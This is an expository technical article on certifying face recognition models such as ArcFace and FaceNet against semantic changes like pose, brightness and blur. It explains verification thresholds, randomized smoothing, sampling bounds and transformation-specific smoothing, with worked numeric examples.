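# Certified robustness of face recognition models under semantic perturbations

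## How face recognition decides, and what a robustness certificate claims

A face recognition model is a neural network that turns a photograph of a face into a list of numbers that is similar for photographs of the same person and dissimilar for photographs of different people. Phones use these models to recognise their owners, airports use them at security gates, and police forces use them to search large collections of photographs. The models work well within limits. Grother, in slides with evaluation results up to 2026, describes a "capture envelope" inside which face recognition ought to work, bounded by conditions that include pose, illumination, expression, blur and occlusion.

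A robustness certificate is a proof that a model's answer stays the same for every change to its input within a stated set. Much of the work on certified robustness concerns small, arbitrary changes to pixel values. For faces, it is more natural to ask about semantic perturbations, which are changes a person could describe in words, such as a turned head, a smile, aging, added glasses, different lighting or blur.

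What such a proof amounts to depends on what counts as the model's answer, and that depends on how an operator uses the model.

### From photograph to match

*ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2018) uses five facial points to cut an aligned crop of 112 by 112 pixels from the photograph, and its network maps the crop to an embedding, a list of 512 numbers. During training, the network has an extra final layer with one reference vector for each person in the training set, about 85,000 people in the main set. Training pulls each embedding towards the right person's vector. The training rule treats the angle between the two as 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees) larger than it is, which forces the network to place the embedding closer than it otherwise would. Deng and colleagues discard the final layer after training, so the finished model contains no list of names and can embed the face of somebody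 who was never in the training data.

*FaceNet* (Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin, 2015) reaches a similar result by training on triples of photographs, two of one person and one of somebody else. The embeddings of the matching pair must be closer together than those of the mismatched pair by a fixed margin. Each embedding has 128 numbers. Retrained versions of the model are now also called FaceNet, and the one that Bhatta, Dhakal and colleagues (2025) tested in *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* produces embeddings of 512 numbers.

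For comparison, both models scale the embedding to length 1, so that every face becomes a point on a sphere and only its direction matters. The usual measure of likeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle θ between two embeddings. It equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles. Schroff and colleagues use squared distance instead, but for vectors of length 1 the two carry the same information, because

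squared distance = 2 − 2 cos θ.

On Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard test made of pairs of photographs, the best cut-off for FaceNet was a squared distance of 1.242 in nearly every test split. That corresponds to a cosine of about 0.38, or an angle of about 68 degrees.

The simplest use of an embedding is verification, which is deciding whether two photographs show the same person. The operator picks a threshold T, and the system declares a match when the similarity is at least T. Suppose the embeddings of a traveller's passport photo and her photo at the gate are 50 degrees apart, a similarity of 0.64, while her sister's gate photo is 65 degrees from the same passport photo, a similarity of 0.42. With T = 0.5 (60 degrees), the system gets both right. The operator can change T without retraining the model, but this can introduce errors. Raising T to 0.7 makes the system reject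 the traveller, which is a false non-match. Lowering it to 0.4 makes the system accept her sister, which is a false match.

The false match rate is the share of different-person pairs that the system declares a match, and the false non-match rate is the share of same-person pairs that it fails to match. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020), an evaluation by the US standards institute, writes them as functions of the decision threshold, FMR(T) and FNMR(T). Access control engineers often speak of false acceptance and false rejection. Biometric Update's *Standard biometrics vocabulary matters ISO standard update coming* points out that those terms depend on what the person claims. For example, if an applicant claims never to have registered before, a false match leads to a false rejection of the claim.

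Raising T lowers one error rate and raises the other, so evaluators usually fix the false match rate and report the false non-match rate. In the later journal version of *ArcFace*, Deng, Guo and colleagues (2021) matched 97.27% of same-person pairs on the IJB-C benchmark at a threshold that wrongly matched one in 10,000 different-person pairs, so the false non-match rate was 2.73%. Grother's slides use a much stricter false match rate of one in a million.

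A typical face in LFW has a comfortable margin before the decision flips. For a version of ArcFace trained on a smaller dataset, Deng and colleagues found a mean angle of about 28 degrees between each photograph and the average embedding of its own person. The mean angle between a person's average embedding and the nearest other person's was about 67 degrees. But LFW is an easy test. Differences in pose and age widen the angle between two photographs of one person, and the best threshold shifts with them. The stronger ArcFace model scored 99.82% on LFW, 95.45% on a variant with large age gaps and 92.08% on a variant with large differences in pose, so semantic changes cause errors even without an attacker.

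### Searching a gallery

Identification searches a gallery of enrolled faces for the person in one photograph, the probe. The system compares the probe's embedding with every enrolled embedding and ranks the results. In a closed set, everyone who appears in a probe is also in the gallery, so the system can return the top-ranked name. In an open set, the person may not be enrolled, so the system also needs a way to report that there is no match.

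The difference matters because, as Bhatta and colleagues stress, a search always returns some enrolled face as its best match, whether or not the person is enrolled. They suspect that when the person is not enrolled, the best match often ranks first because of an incidental likeness in expression, beard or lighting. The common remedy is again a threshold, below which the system reports no match. Search has its own two error rates. The false positive identification rate measures how often a stranger receives an enrolled person's name, and the false negative identification rate measures how often the search misses someone who is enrolled.

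Both rates depend on more than the threshold. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021) writes the false positive identification rate as FPIR(N, T), where N is the number of people enrolled and T is the threshold. If the threshold gives a false match rate of one in a million, a stranger searched against a gallery of a million people, with one photograph each, can expect one false match on average. The chance of at least one would be about 63% if the comparisons were independent, though with real faces they are not. A threshold that is very strict for a passport gate, which compares a traveller with a single photograph, can therefore be too loose for a large search.

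Most certification methods were developed for image classifiers, which choose one label from a fixed list. Closed-set identification works the same way, so Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Assessing and Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition*, treat a face recognition model as a function that assigns a probability to each identity on a fixed list and returns the most likely one. Paik, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certifiably Robust Face Recognition*, observe that a deployed face model has no predetermined classes or class scores, only unit vectors and the angles between them, so classifier methods do not carry over directly to open-set use. They base their guarantee on a limit to how fast the embedding can change as the input changes, the approach used in Lipschitz-constrained face models.

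### What an attack proves and what a certificate proves

An adversarial example is an input altered by a change from an allowed set, on which the model's output differs from its output on the original. An attack is a procedure that searches for such examples. It looks for the worst case, whether or not anyone intends harm. Random trials are a poor substitute because, according to *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), adversarial examples take fairly little computation to find but rarely turn up by chance unless the change is large.

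The traveller at the gate matched her passport photo with a similarity of 0.64, above the threshold of 0.5. Suppose she may turn her head by up to 10 degrees to either side, and let w be the lowest similarity to the passport photo in that range. The match holds for every allowed turn exactly when w is at least 0.5. Nobody can try every angle, so w can't be measured directly.

An attack gives an upper bound on w. If it finds a turn of 7 degrees to the left at which the similarity is 0.46, anyone can confirm the failure by running the model on that image. If it tries 10,000 turns and the lowest similarity among them is 0.55, then w is at most 0.55, but it could still be 0.46 at an angle the search missed. Pérez and colleagues note that an attack's failure to find an adversarial example does not imply that none exists. This matters in practice. Brau and colleagues describe a pattern in which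 a defence holds up against known attacks until stronger or better-tuned ones weaken it.

A certificate gives a lower bound on w, derived mathematically from the model. If the bound is 0.52, the match holds at every turn up to 10 degrees, including turns that nobody will ever photograph. Paik and colleagues illustrate the strength of this result with an imagined adversary who has unlimited computing power, runs every possible attack on the given input, and still fails.

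If the derivation yields only 0.41, however, the analyst has no certificate, and the true w could be 0.41 or 0.60. The match may be fragile, or the approximations in the derivation may be too loose. Such approximations are hard to avoid because exact verification of common neural networks is NP-complete, and no efficient general method is known for problems of this class. Brau and colleagues therefore define a verifier as a program that either establishes robustness or may answer "unknown". Only a complete verifier must produce a counterexample whenever robustness fails. An "unknown" from any other verifier means that it failed to prove robustness, and the match may still be robust.

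Being robust and being certifiable are separate properties, and Brau and colleagues give an example of each without the other. A model trained on heavily varied images may be hard to fool, with no way to prove it. A linear classifier is trivial to certify, because a formula gives the distance from any input to its decision boundary, but it is easy to fool if those distances are small.

### The form of the claim

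Every certificate in this field has the same logical form. Write x for the input image, f for the model, S for the set of allowed changes, and T(x, δ) for the image that results from applying the change δ to x (this T is a transformation, unrelated to the threshold). The certificate then states:

for every δ in S, f(T(x, δ)) = f(x).

A robustness certificate is a guarantee that a given model's output for a given input stays the same under every change in a specified set. Some certificates hold with a high stated confidence instead of certainty, such as those from randomized smoothing, which replaces the model with its average or majority output over randomly perturbed inputs.

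A certificate applies only to a specific photograph, perturbation set S and function f. A certificate for one photograph of the traveller does not extend to another taken a minute later. A certificate for turns of the head does not cover turns of the head in dimmer light unless S contains the combination. The function f has to include everything that affects the answer. In verification, f includes the network, the passport photo on file and the threshold. In identification, it includes the network, the whole gallery and the threshold if there is one. An operator who enrols a thousand new people therefore changes f, and the old certificates no longer apply.

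A certificate also has to define carefully what it guarantees about the output. Almost any change to a photograph moves its embedding a little, so a guarantee that the embedding stays identical would almost never hold. Analysts usually certify either that the decision (a name or a match) stays the same or that the embedding moves no more than a set distance.

A certificate establishes that a model's answer is stable, but not that it is correct, because the formula compares the model's output with its own earlier output and does not include the person's true identity. If the model is confidently wrong, as Brau and colleagues put it, a certificate guarantees that it remains so throughout the neighbourhood. With the loose threshold of 0.4, the sister's false match could receive a valid certificate for small turns of her head. The problem is worse for a closed-set model, which has to return some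 enrolled name even for a stranger's face. The analyst may then be able to prove that the model returns the same wrong name under every permitted change of pose.

### Certified radius and certified accuracy

Often S is a ball, meaning all changes up to a certain size r. The certified radius of an input is the largest r for which the method can prove that the output stays the same. It is a lower bound on the size of the smallest change that alters the output, and because the proof may be loose, the true size may be much larger. The radius is measured in the same units as the change, so a radius in degrees of rotation and a radius in pixel values can't be compared to judge which shows greater robustness.

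To summarise a whole test set, researchers report certified accuracy at radius r, the share of test inputs that the model recognises correctly and that also have a certified radius of at least r. The requirement of correctness keeps certified mistakes out of the score. Take five invented test faces, and an attack that tries changes up to size 0.5:

| Face | Recognised correctly | Certified radius | Attack up to size 0.5 |
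|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.9 | no failure found |
| B | yes | 0.6 | no failure found |
| C | yes | 0.2 | no failure found |
| D | yes | 0 | failure found |
| E | no | 1.1 | already wrong |

Certified accuracy at radius r is the percentage of faces that the model identifies correctly and that have a certified radius of at least r. Ordinary accuracy here is 80%. Certified accuracy is 40% at radius 0.5, where only faces A and B count, and 20% at radius 0.7. Face E has the largest certified radius but never counts, because the model misidentifies it. As r increases, certified accuracy stays level or falls.

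Robust accuracy under attack, the share of faces still recognised correctly after the attack's search, is 60% in this example. The quantity of interest is true robust accuracy, the share of faces that are recognised correctly and that no change up to size 0.5 can break. It lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack. Its exact value here depends on face C, which has neither a certificate at that size nor a known failure. A wide gap between the two percentages means that the robustness of many faces is unknown. Better proofs can narrow the gap by raising certified accuracy, and better attacks can narrow it by lowering accuracy under attack.

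Pérez and colleagues found very low certified accuracy for ArcFace and two versions of FaceNet under changes they assumed would preserve a person's identity, and concluded that stronger attacks can fool these models. Their own attacks proved that the models fail on some faces. For the other faces, low certified accuracy means only that robustness was not proven, so it does not show that stronger attacks would succeed. Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack are also reliable lower and upper bounds on a model's true robustness only when both are measured on the same model, faces and set of changes. Pérez and colleagues attacked the original networks but certified smoothed versions of them, so their figures do not meet this condition.

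## How random noise produces a guarantee

Pérez and colleagues used randomized smoothing to produce the models they certified. The method needs no knowledge of a network's inner workings, so it works on networks too large for most other proof techniques. Earlier researchers had proved weaker guarantees for it before Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the strongest one that the available information allows.

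### From a base model to a smoothed model

Let f be the base model, here a closed-set face recognition model that returns a name, and let x be its input, a list of numbers. The numbers can be pixel values or, for semantic changes, amounts of pose or smile. Smoothing works as follows:

1. Add an independent random number to each entry of x, drawn from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.
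2. Run f on the noisy copy and record the name it returns.
3. Repeat many times and return the most frequent name.

The result is the smoothed model, g. Strictly, g(x) is the name with the highest probability over all possible noise, and a finite number of repetitions only estimates it.

A tiny change to x changes the vote shares behind g only slightly, even though it can flip the base model's answer. The noisy copies of x form a cloud around it, and a small change to x moves the cloud slightly. The old and new clouds mostly overlap, so f receives nearly the same mixture of inputs and returns nearly the same mixture of names.

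### The certified radius

Let pA be the probability that f returns the most frequent name on a noisy copy of x, and pB the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that g returns the same name for every change δ whose length is less than

R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

The length of δ, written ‖δ‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from the standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1) falls below z. Its inverse Φ⁻¹ turns a probability back into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) ≈ −1.28.

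Suppose that with σ = 0.5 the model gives the traveller's photograph her own name on 90% of noisy copies and her sister's name on the other 10%. Then

R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64.

The certificate covers a change of 0.4 in each of two entries, which has length 0.57, but not a change of 0.5 in each, which has length 0.71. The radius shrinks to zero as the two names approach equal shares and grows without limit as pA approaches 1.

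### Why the radius holds

For a fixed change δ, the proof uses the worst base model that fits what the analyst knows, which is only that f returns the traveller's name on 90% of the cloud around x. The worst such model is the one that returns her name least often in the cloud around x + δ. It assigns her name to points that are common in the cloud around x and rare in the cloud around x + δ.

For two normal distributions of equal spread, the ratio of new density to old density depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ, and it rises steadily with that distance. The opponent's best design therefore divides the space with a flat boundary at right angles to δ, giving the traveller's name to every point on the near side and her sister's to every point beyond it. Cohen and colleagues derive this from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about the best way to tell two distributions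 apart.

The boundary has to lie 1.28σ beyond x, because 90% of a normal distribution lies below 1.28 standard deviations. Moving the centre of the cloud towards the boundary by ‖δ‖ leaves the traveller's name with a share of

Φ(1.28 − ‖δ‖/σ).

With σ = 0.5, her share falls from 90% to about 75% after a move of 0.3, to 61% after 0.5, and to 50% after 0.64. Since even the worst possible f keeps her in the majority for moves up to 0.64, the actual network must too. With more than two names, the opponent can also raise the runner-up's share, to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + ‖δ‖/σ). The two shares are equal when ‖δ‖ = R.

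*ANCER* (Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues, 2021) gives a shorter proof, based on the fact that Φ⁻¹ of any name's share changes by at most 1/σ per unit of movement in x. In the example, the leader starts 2.56 ahead on this scale. The lead can shrink by at most 2/σ = 4 per unit, because the leader may fall while the runner-up rises, so the leader stays ahead for any movement shorter than 0.64. The proof also covers smoothed models that average the base model's probabilities instead of counting votes, which is how Pérez and colleagues define theirs.

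Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger region from pA and pB alone. For any change longer than R, some classifier matches the known probabilities but makes g return another name. A real network is rarely this worst case, so its true radius may be much larger. Cohen and colleagues construct a model whose smoothed answer never changes, but whose certified radius at one input can be arbitrarily close to zero. For a two-class linear classifier, by contrast, smoothing doesn't change the predictions, and R equals the exact distance to the decision boundary.

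### Unequal noise and ellipsoids

The same σ in every direction makes sense for pixels, which share a scale. It makes less sense for semantic attributes, since a unit of smile and a unit of pose may not be comparable. Eiras and colleagues therefore let the noise differ by direction. They draw it from a normal distribution with covariance matrix Σ, which has the variance of each entry's noise on its diagonal and any correlations between entries off it. The smoothed model's answer then stays the same for every δ that satisfies

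√(δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ) ≤ ½ (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

These changes fill an ellipsoid, a ball stretched by different amounts in different directions. If the noise in each entry is independent, with standard deviations σ₁, σ₂ and so on, the left side becomes √(δ₁²/σ₁² + δ₂²/σ₂² + …), which measures each part of the change in units of the standard deviation of its own noise.

We recover the ball by setting every standard deviation to the same σ, so that Σ = σ²I, where I is the identity matrix. The left side becomes ‖δ‖/σ, and multiplying both sides by σ gives ‖δ‖ ≤ R.

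If the noise is 0.5 for pose and 0.2 for age, with pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1 as before, the right side is 1.28. The certificate then covers pose changes up to 0.64 or age changes up to 0.26 when only one attribute changes. It does not cover a pose change of 0.5 combined with an age change of 0.2, even though each is within its own limit, because √(1 + 1) = 1.41 exceeds 1.28.

An ellipsoid has no single radius, so Eiras and colleagues use two measures to compare it with a ball. The first is the radius of the largest ball that fits inside the ellipsoid, which equals the smallest standard deviation times the right side, or 0.26 here. The second, the proxy radius, is the radius of a ball with the same volume, about 0.41 here. It is useful for comparing overall size, but not every change up to 0.41 is safe. An age change of 0.3, for example, is outside the ellipsoid.

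### Estimating the probabilities by sampling

Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so the analyst has to estimate it. Cohen and colleagues do this in four steps:

1. Draw a small sample of noisy copies and take the most frequent name as the candidate.
2. Draw a new, much larger sample of n copies and count how often f returns the candidate.
3. Use the count to compute a lower bound on pA that has a probability of at most α of being too high.
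4. If the bound is above ½, return the name and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain, which means issuing no certificate.

Cohen and colleagues used 100 copies for the first sample and 100,000 for the second, while Pérez and colleagues used 100 and 10,000. Both set α to 0.001. The samples have to be separate because a name can come out on top partly by luck, and using the same draws to measure its share would then make it look more probable than it is. If the first sample produces the wrong candidate, the method usually abstains, because that candidate's share of the second sample is rarely large enough to give a bound above ½.

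The simpler radius formula in the last step comes from assuming the worst case, in which the runner-up receives all the remaining probability. Then pB is at most 1 − pA, and because Φ⁻¹(1 − p) = −Φ⁻¹(p), the two terms of the theorem combine into one. Cohen and colleagues found that most of the remaining probability usually goes to a single runner-up, so the assumption reduces the radius only slightly.

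The simpler procedure loses more of the radius when many names share the remaining votes. If the leader has 45% and no other name has more than 20%, the full theorem gives a radius of 0.36σ, but the simpler procedure abstains. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) notes that bounding both probabilities helps most at high noise levels, where the votes are more spread out, but requires more careful statistics because the estimates depend on one another. *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) addresses this by dividing α among the separate bounds so that the total risk of error stays at α.

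The lower bound usually comes from the Clopper–Pearson method, which finds the smallest pA compatible with the count at the chosen confidence. If f returns the traveller's name on 9,000 of 10,000 noisy copies, the bound is about 0.89 and the radius at σ = 0.5 is 0.61, instead of the 0.64 that pA = 0.9 would give. If it returns her name on 90 of 100 copies, the bound is only 0.78 and the radius falls to 0.38. The model is no less robust in the second case, but the radius is smaller because 100 copies provide weaker evidence than 10,000.

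The error rate α is an upper bound on the probability that the procedure issues a false certificate. This probability is over the random draws of noise, not over the attacker's attempts. If the lower bound on pA is correct, the guarantee holds for every change inside the radius. The error rate applies to each input separately. Pérez and colleagues certified 500 identities, so at α = 0.001 the expected number of false certificates is at most 0.5. An analyst can choose a small α because Cohen and colleagues found that certified accuracy changes little as α varies.

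### The ceiling on the radius

Suppose f returns the same name on every one of the n noisy copies. The true pA might be 1, but the sample can't prove that, because a rare failure might simply not have turned up. The Clopper–Pearson bound generally has no closed formula, as *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency* (2024) notes, but in the unanimous case it is simply α^(1/n). The radius can therefore never exceed

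σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

With 10,000 samples and α = 0.001, the bound is about 0.9993 and the radius is at most about 3.2σ. The ceiling rises very slowly with more samples:

| Samples, all unanimous | Lower bound on pA (α = 0.001) | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ |
| 10,000 | 0.9993 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.999993 | 4.35σ |

Pérez and colleagues tried noise levels from 0.1 to 1 when they used equal noise in all directions. At 0.1, no face could receive a radius above 0.32, even if the model's answer never changed.

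On a graph of certified accuracy against radius, the ceiling appears as a sudden drop to zero. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann, 2021) lists these "certified accuracy waterfalls" among the method's serious problems. The drop only marks the radius beyond which nothing can be certified from the sample, though it is easily mistaken for a collapse of the model.

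Each sample takes one run of the network, so raising the largest radius that can be certified takes a lot of computation. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) reduces the number of samples required when an analyst only needs to know whether an input is robust at one chosen radius. Its procedures use confidence sequences, bounds that remain valid as samples accumulate, so the analyst can stop sampling as soon as the answer is clear. The paper also gives a randomized version of the Clopper–Pearson bound that produces strictly stronger certificates.

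### Choosing the noise level

For a given pA, a larger σ increases the radius because σ multiplies the whole formula, but more noise also makes the input harder to recognise, which lowers pA. In the traveller's case, doubling σ from 0.5 to 1 increases the radius only if pA stays above about 0.74. If pA falls to 0.7, the radius shrinks from 0.64 to 0.52.

Cohen and colleagues measured this trade on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes. They trained each base model on images with the same level of noise that they later used for smoothing, because a network that has only seen clean images has no reason to classify noisy ones correctly. The table gives their certified accuracy at several radii, along with the ceiling that 100,000 samples impose:

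| σ | Ceiling | Radius 0 | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.46 | 83% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 77% | 61% | 42% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 1.91 | 66% | 55% | 43% | 22% | 8% |
| 1.00 | 3.81 | 47% | 41% | 34% | 22% | 14% |

The column for radius 0 shows the smoothed model's ordinary accuracy, which falls from 83% to 47% as the noise increases. But the noisiest model has certificates at larger radii than the others. No row is best at every radius, so the right σ depends on the size of the changes the operator cares about.

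The number of entries in x, d, also matters. The typical length of the noise grows with √d, so if a model can tolerate only a fixed total length of noise, σ has to shrink in proportion to 1/√d, and the radius shrinks with it. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes an upper limit on the radius that falls at this rate. Cohen and colleagues are less pessimistic about large images because they remain recognisable under more noise per pixel than small ones.

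ArcFace's 112 by 112 pixel colour crop has 37,632 entries, so noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical length of about 97, compared with about 1.1 when the same σ is applied to five semantic attributes. The units differ, so these lengths don't show which model is more robust, but smoothing over a few attributes avoids most of the problem caused by high dimension.

### Why each noise level defines a different model

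The noise level σ is part of the definition of g. Changing σ changes the vote shares and sometimes the winning name, so smoothing the same base model f at σ = 0.25 and at σ = 1 produces two different functions. Both also differ from f, and the theorem gives no guarantee about what f returns on an input without noise.

A fixed σ is too high for some inputs and needlessly low for others, but choosing σ separately for each input may produce certificates that contradict one another. Suppose an analyst uses σ = 0.25 for one photograph and certifies the traveller's name within a radius of 0.6. For a second photograph, at a distance of 1 from the first, the analyst uses σ = 1 and certifies her sister's name within a radius of 0.7. The two balls overlap, and no single model can give an input in the overlap both names, even though each certificate is correct for the model smoothed with its own σ.

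Súkeník and colleagues showed that earlier methods that vary the noise level σ between inputs lacked formal guarantees. A valid version is possible, but only if σ changes very slowly from one input to the next, and it must change even more slowly as the dimension grows. *SmoothMix* (2021) includes a related proof that, in high dimensions, worst-case certificates become small unless σ is almost constant across the certified region.

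Eiras and colleagues avoid this problem by giving their system a memory. The system chooses Σ for each input and stores the regions it has already certified. In their reported results, it abstains whenever a new region overlaps a stored one. On CIFAR-10, with base models trained by Cohen and colleagues' method, this raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 51% to 77%. However, the system's answer can depend on which inputs it has processed before and in what order.

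Reporting only the best results across several noise levels creates a milder version of the same problem. Pérez and colleagues plot certified accuracy for ArcFace and FaceNet this way, so there may be no single smoothed model that matches any one curve along its whole length.

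## Defining a semantic change with image formulas or generative models

Smoothing certifies a model against changes to the numbers that make up its input. If those numbers are pixel values, the certified region is a ball of images, which describes a semantic change poorly. In *Transformation-Specific Smoothing for Robustness Certification*, Li, Weber and colleagues calculate that brightening an ImageNet photograph by 10% moves it a Euclidean distance of about 38.7, because each of its roughly 150,000 pixel values changes by 0.1. For ArcFace's smaller crop, the distance is about 19. By comparison, the noisiest model that Cohen and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 could not be certified for a radius above 3.81.

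A larger ball would not help. Brightening the crop by 50% moves it by 97, but every possible crop is within 97 of a uniform mid-grey image, since no pixel value between 0 and 1 is more than 0.5 from the middle. Balls of that radius around photographs of two different people would therefore both contain the grey image, and no model can assign it to both people.

Head rotation poses a similar problem. Any ball that contains a picture of a head facing left and one of it facing right also contains their pixel-by-pixel average, which shows two overlapping heads rather than one head at any angle. *Robustness Certification of Generative Models* (Mirman, Gehr and Vechev, 2020) uses this example to show why many existing proof methods fail on visible changes.

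The certificate needs a transformation T(x, δ) in which δ consists of a few meaningful numbers, such as an angle or a change in brightness, with a limit on each. The number of parameters strongly affects what can be certified. *DeformRS* (Alfarra, Bibi et al., 2021) first let every pixel move independently, which takes two parameters per pixel, and certified about 60% of CIFAR-10 images against displacement fields of ℓ2 length 2. Shifting a whole 32 by 32 image by two pixels already gives a length of 64, because all 1,024 pixels move (√1,024 × 2 = 64). When *DeformRS* instead described a shift by two numbers, one horizontal and one vertical, it certified 88.8% of images against shifts of up to five pixels.

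An analyst can obtain T by writing down a formula for the change or by training a generative model to produce it.

### Smoothing over the parameters of a formula

Some semantic changes have simple formulas. A brightness change adds the same number b to every pixel value. A contrast change multiplies every value by the same factor. Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighborhood, with weights that follow a bell curve.

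*TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) adds random noise to the formula's parameter rather than to individual pixels. For brightness, the smoothed model draws a random shift ε from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ and adds the same shift to every pixel before each run of the base model. Suppose σ is 0.3 and the base model gives the traveller's name on 90% of these copies and her sister's on the rest. The radius formula from the last section gives 0.3 × 1.28 ≈ 0.38, so the smoothed model's answer holds for every brightness change up to 38% of the full range. Measured in pixel space, a 38% change has a length of about 75.

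The proof works because brightness changes combine neatly. If an attacker brightens the photograph by b and the smoothed model then adds ε, the result is

(x + b) + ε = x + (b + ε).

The base model thus receives the same brighter and darker versions of x as before, but with different probabilities, because the centre of the bell curve has moved from 0 to b. The old and new curves overlap, and the worst-case argument from the last section applies along a single line of brightness values.

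Brightness changes combine in this way only if the formula leaves values above 1 and below 0 unclipped. A camera clips them to pure white or black, and darkening the picture afterwards does not bring back the lost detail.

### Resolvable transformations

Li and colleagues call a transformation resolvable if applying it twice always equals applying it once with some other parameter. Formally, for every α there must be a function γ_α such that

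T(T(x, α), β) = T(x, γ_α(β)) for every image x and every β.

The function γ_α must also be smooth and one-to-one, with a Jacobian that never vanishes, so that we can calculate how the attacker's change α alters the noise distribution. We can then apply the same worst-case reasoning to the old and new distributions to determine whether the top predicted identity is guaranteed to stay the same.

The easiest case is an additive transformation, for which γ_α(β) = α + β. Brightness is additive, and Gaussian blur is too if its parameter is the variance of the Gaussian kernel, because blurring twice adds the variances. Translation is additive if the formula moves the image by whole pixels and fills the gap at the edge with a reflection of the image. It is not additive if the formula fills the gap with black, because content that leaves the frame can't return.

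Blur cannot be negative, so normal noise, which is negative half the time, does not suit it. Li and colleagues found that exponential noise usually certifies more. Suppose the variance of the random blur follows an exponential distribution with mean 10, and other names receive 10% of the votes. Extra blur of variance α multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^(α/10). The other names therefore can't reach 50% until e^(α/10) = 5, which gives a certified variance of about 16. Normal noise with the same standard deviation would give 12.8 if blur could be negative.

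Brightness and contrast together are resolvable but not additive. Li and colleagues write the joint change as e^k(x + b), where k controls contrast and b brightness. If an attacker applies (k, b) and the smoothed model then applies random amounts (k′, b′), the result is

e^(k + k′) (x + b + e^(−k) b′).

The contrast parameters add up, but the attacker's contrast change also rescales the brightness noise. The noise distribution moves and changes its spread as well. With noise of standard deviation σ for contrast and τ for brightness, the certificate covers every pair (k, b) that satisfies

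√((k/σ)² + (b/(e^(−k)τ))²) < ½ (Φ⁻¹(p̃A) − Φ⁻¹(p̃B)).

This resembles the ellipsoid condition in the last section, except that p̃A and p̃B are the two vote shares corrected for the changed spread.

### Why interpolation breaks the proof for rotation

Rotating a digital image twice by 15 degrees does not give exactly the same result as rotating it once by 30 degrees, though the two are equivalent in geometry. After a rotation, most points of the new pixel grid fall between points of the old one, so the program has to estimate their values from neighbouring pixels. The usual method, bilinear interpolation, takes a weighted average of the four nearest pixels, and rotating twice repeats this averaging.

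A single row of pixels shows the effect. Moving the values 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 half a pixel to the right with interpolation gives 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0. A second half-pixel move gives 0, 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, but moving the original row by one whole pixel gives 0, 0, 0, 1, 0. The difference between these last two results is the interpolation error, which has a length of about 0.61.

Interpolation error is often invisible, but it invalidates the proof. If an attacker submits a rotated photograph, the smoothed model's random rotations produce images that have been interpolated twice, while rotating the original photograph produces images that have been interpolated only once. The two sets may have no images in common, so the 90% vote on one doesn't constrain the vote on the other. A worst-case base model could return the right name for every image in the first set and the wrong name for every image in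 the second.

Li and colleagues get around this by returning to pixel noise and covering the range of angles with many small balls:

1. Rotate the photograph to a series of closely spaced angles across the range.
2. Use ordinary pixel smoothing to certify a ball of radius R around each rotated image.
3. Compute an upper bound M on the pixel distance between the photograph at any angle in the range and its nearest rotated copy.
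4. If M is smaller than the smallest R, the whole range has a certificate.

Step 3 has to cover infinitely many angles, so Li and colleagues measure the distance at a second, finer set of angles and use a Lipschitz constant to bound how much it can change between them. The finer set makes M tighter without extra runs of the network. They also black out everything outside the largest circle that fits in the image, because corners entering and leaving the frame would cause sudden jumps in pixel values.

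The table compares the approach's certified accuracy on 500 ImageNet photographs with its accuracy under attacks that adapt to the model. An undefended network of the same design scored 74.4% on unaltered photographs.

| Change | Range | Smoothed, certified | Smoothed, under attack | Undefended, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | ±40% | 70.0% | 70.4% | 18.4% |
| Brightness and contrast | ±40% each | 61.4% | 68.4% | 0.0% |
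| Gaussian blur | variance up to 36 | 51.6% | 52.6% | 8.2% |
| Translation | up to 100 pixels | 50.0% | 69.2% | 46.2% |
| Rotation | ±30° | 30.4% | 37.8% | 37.0% |
| Scaling | ±30% | 26.4% | 36.4% | 49.8% |

For brightness and blur, the proof is nearly tight, and the smoothed model is far more robust than the undefended one. For rotation and scaling, which both involve interpolation, the proof has a real drawback. Under scaling attacks, the undefended network was correct more often than the smoothed one, though it has no proof of robustness.

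### Other ways to handle interpolation

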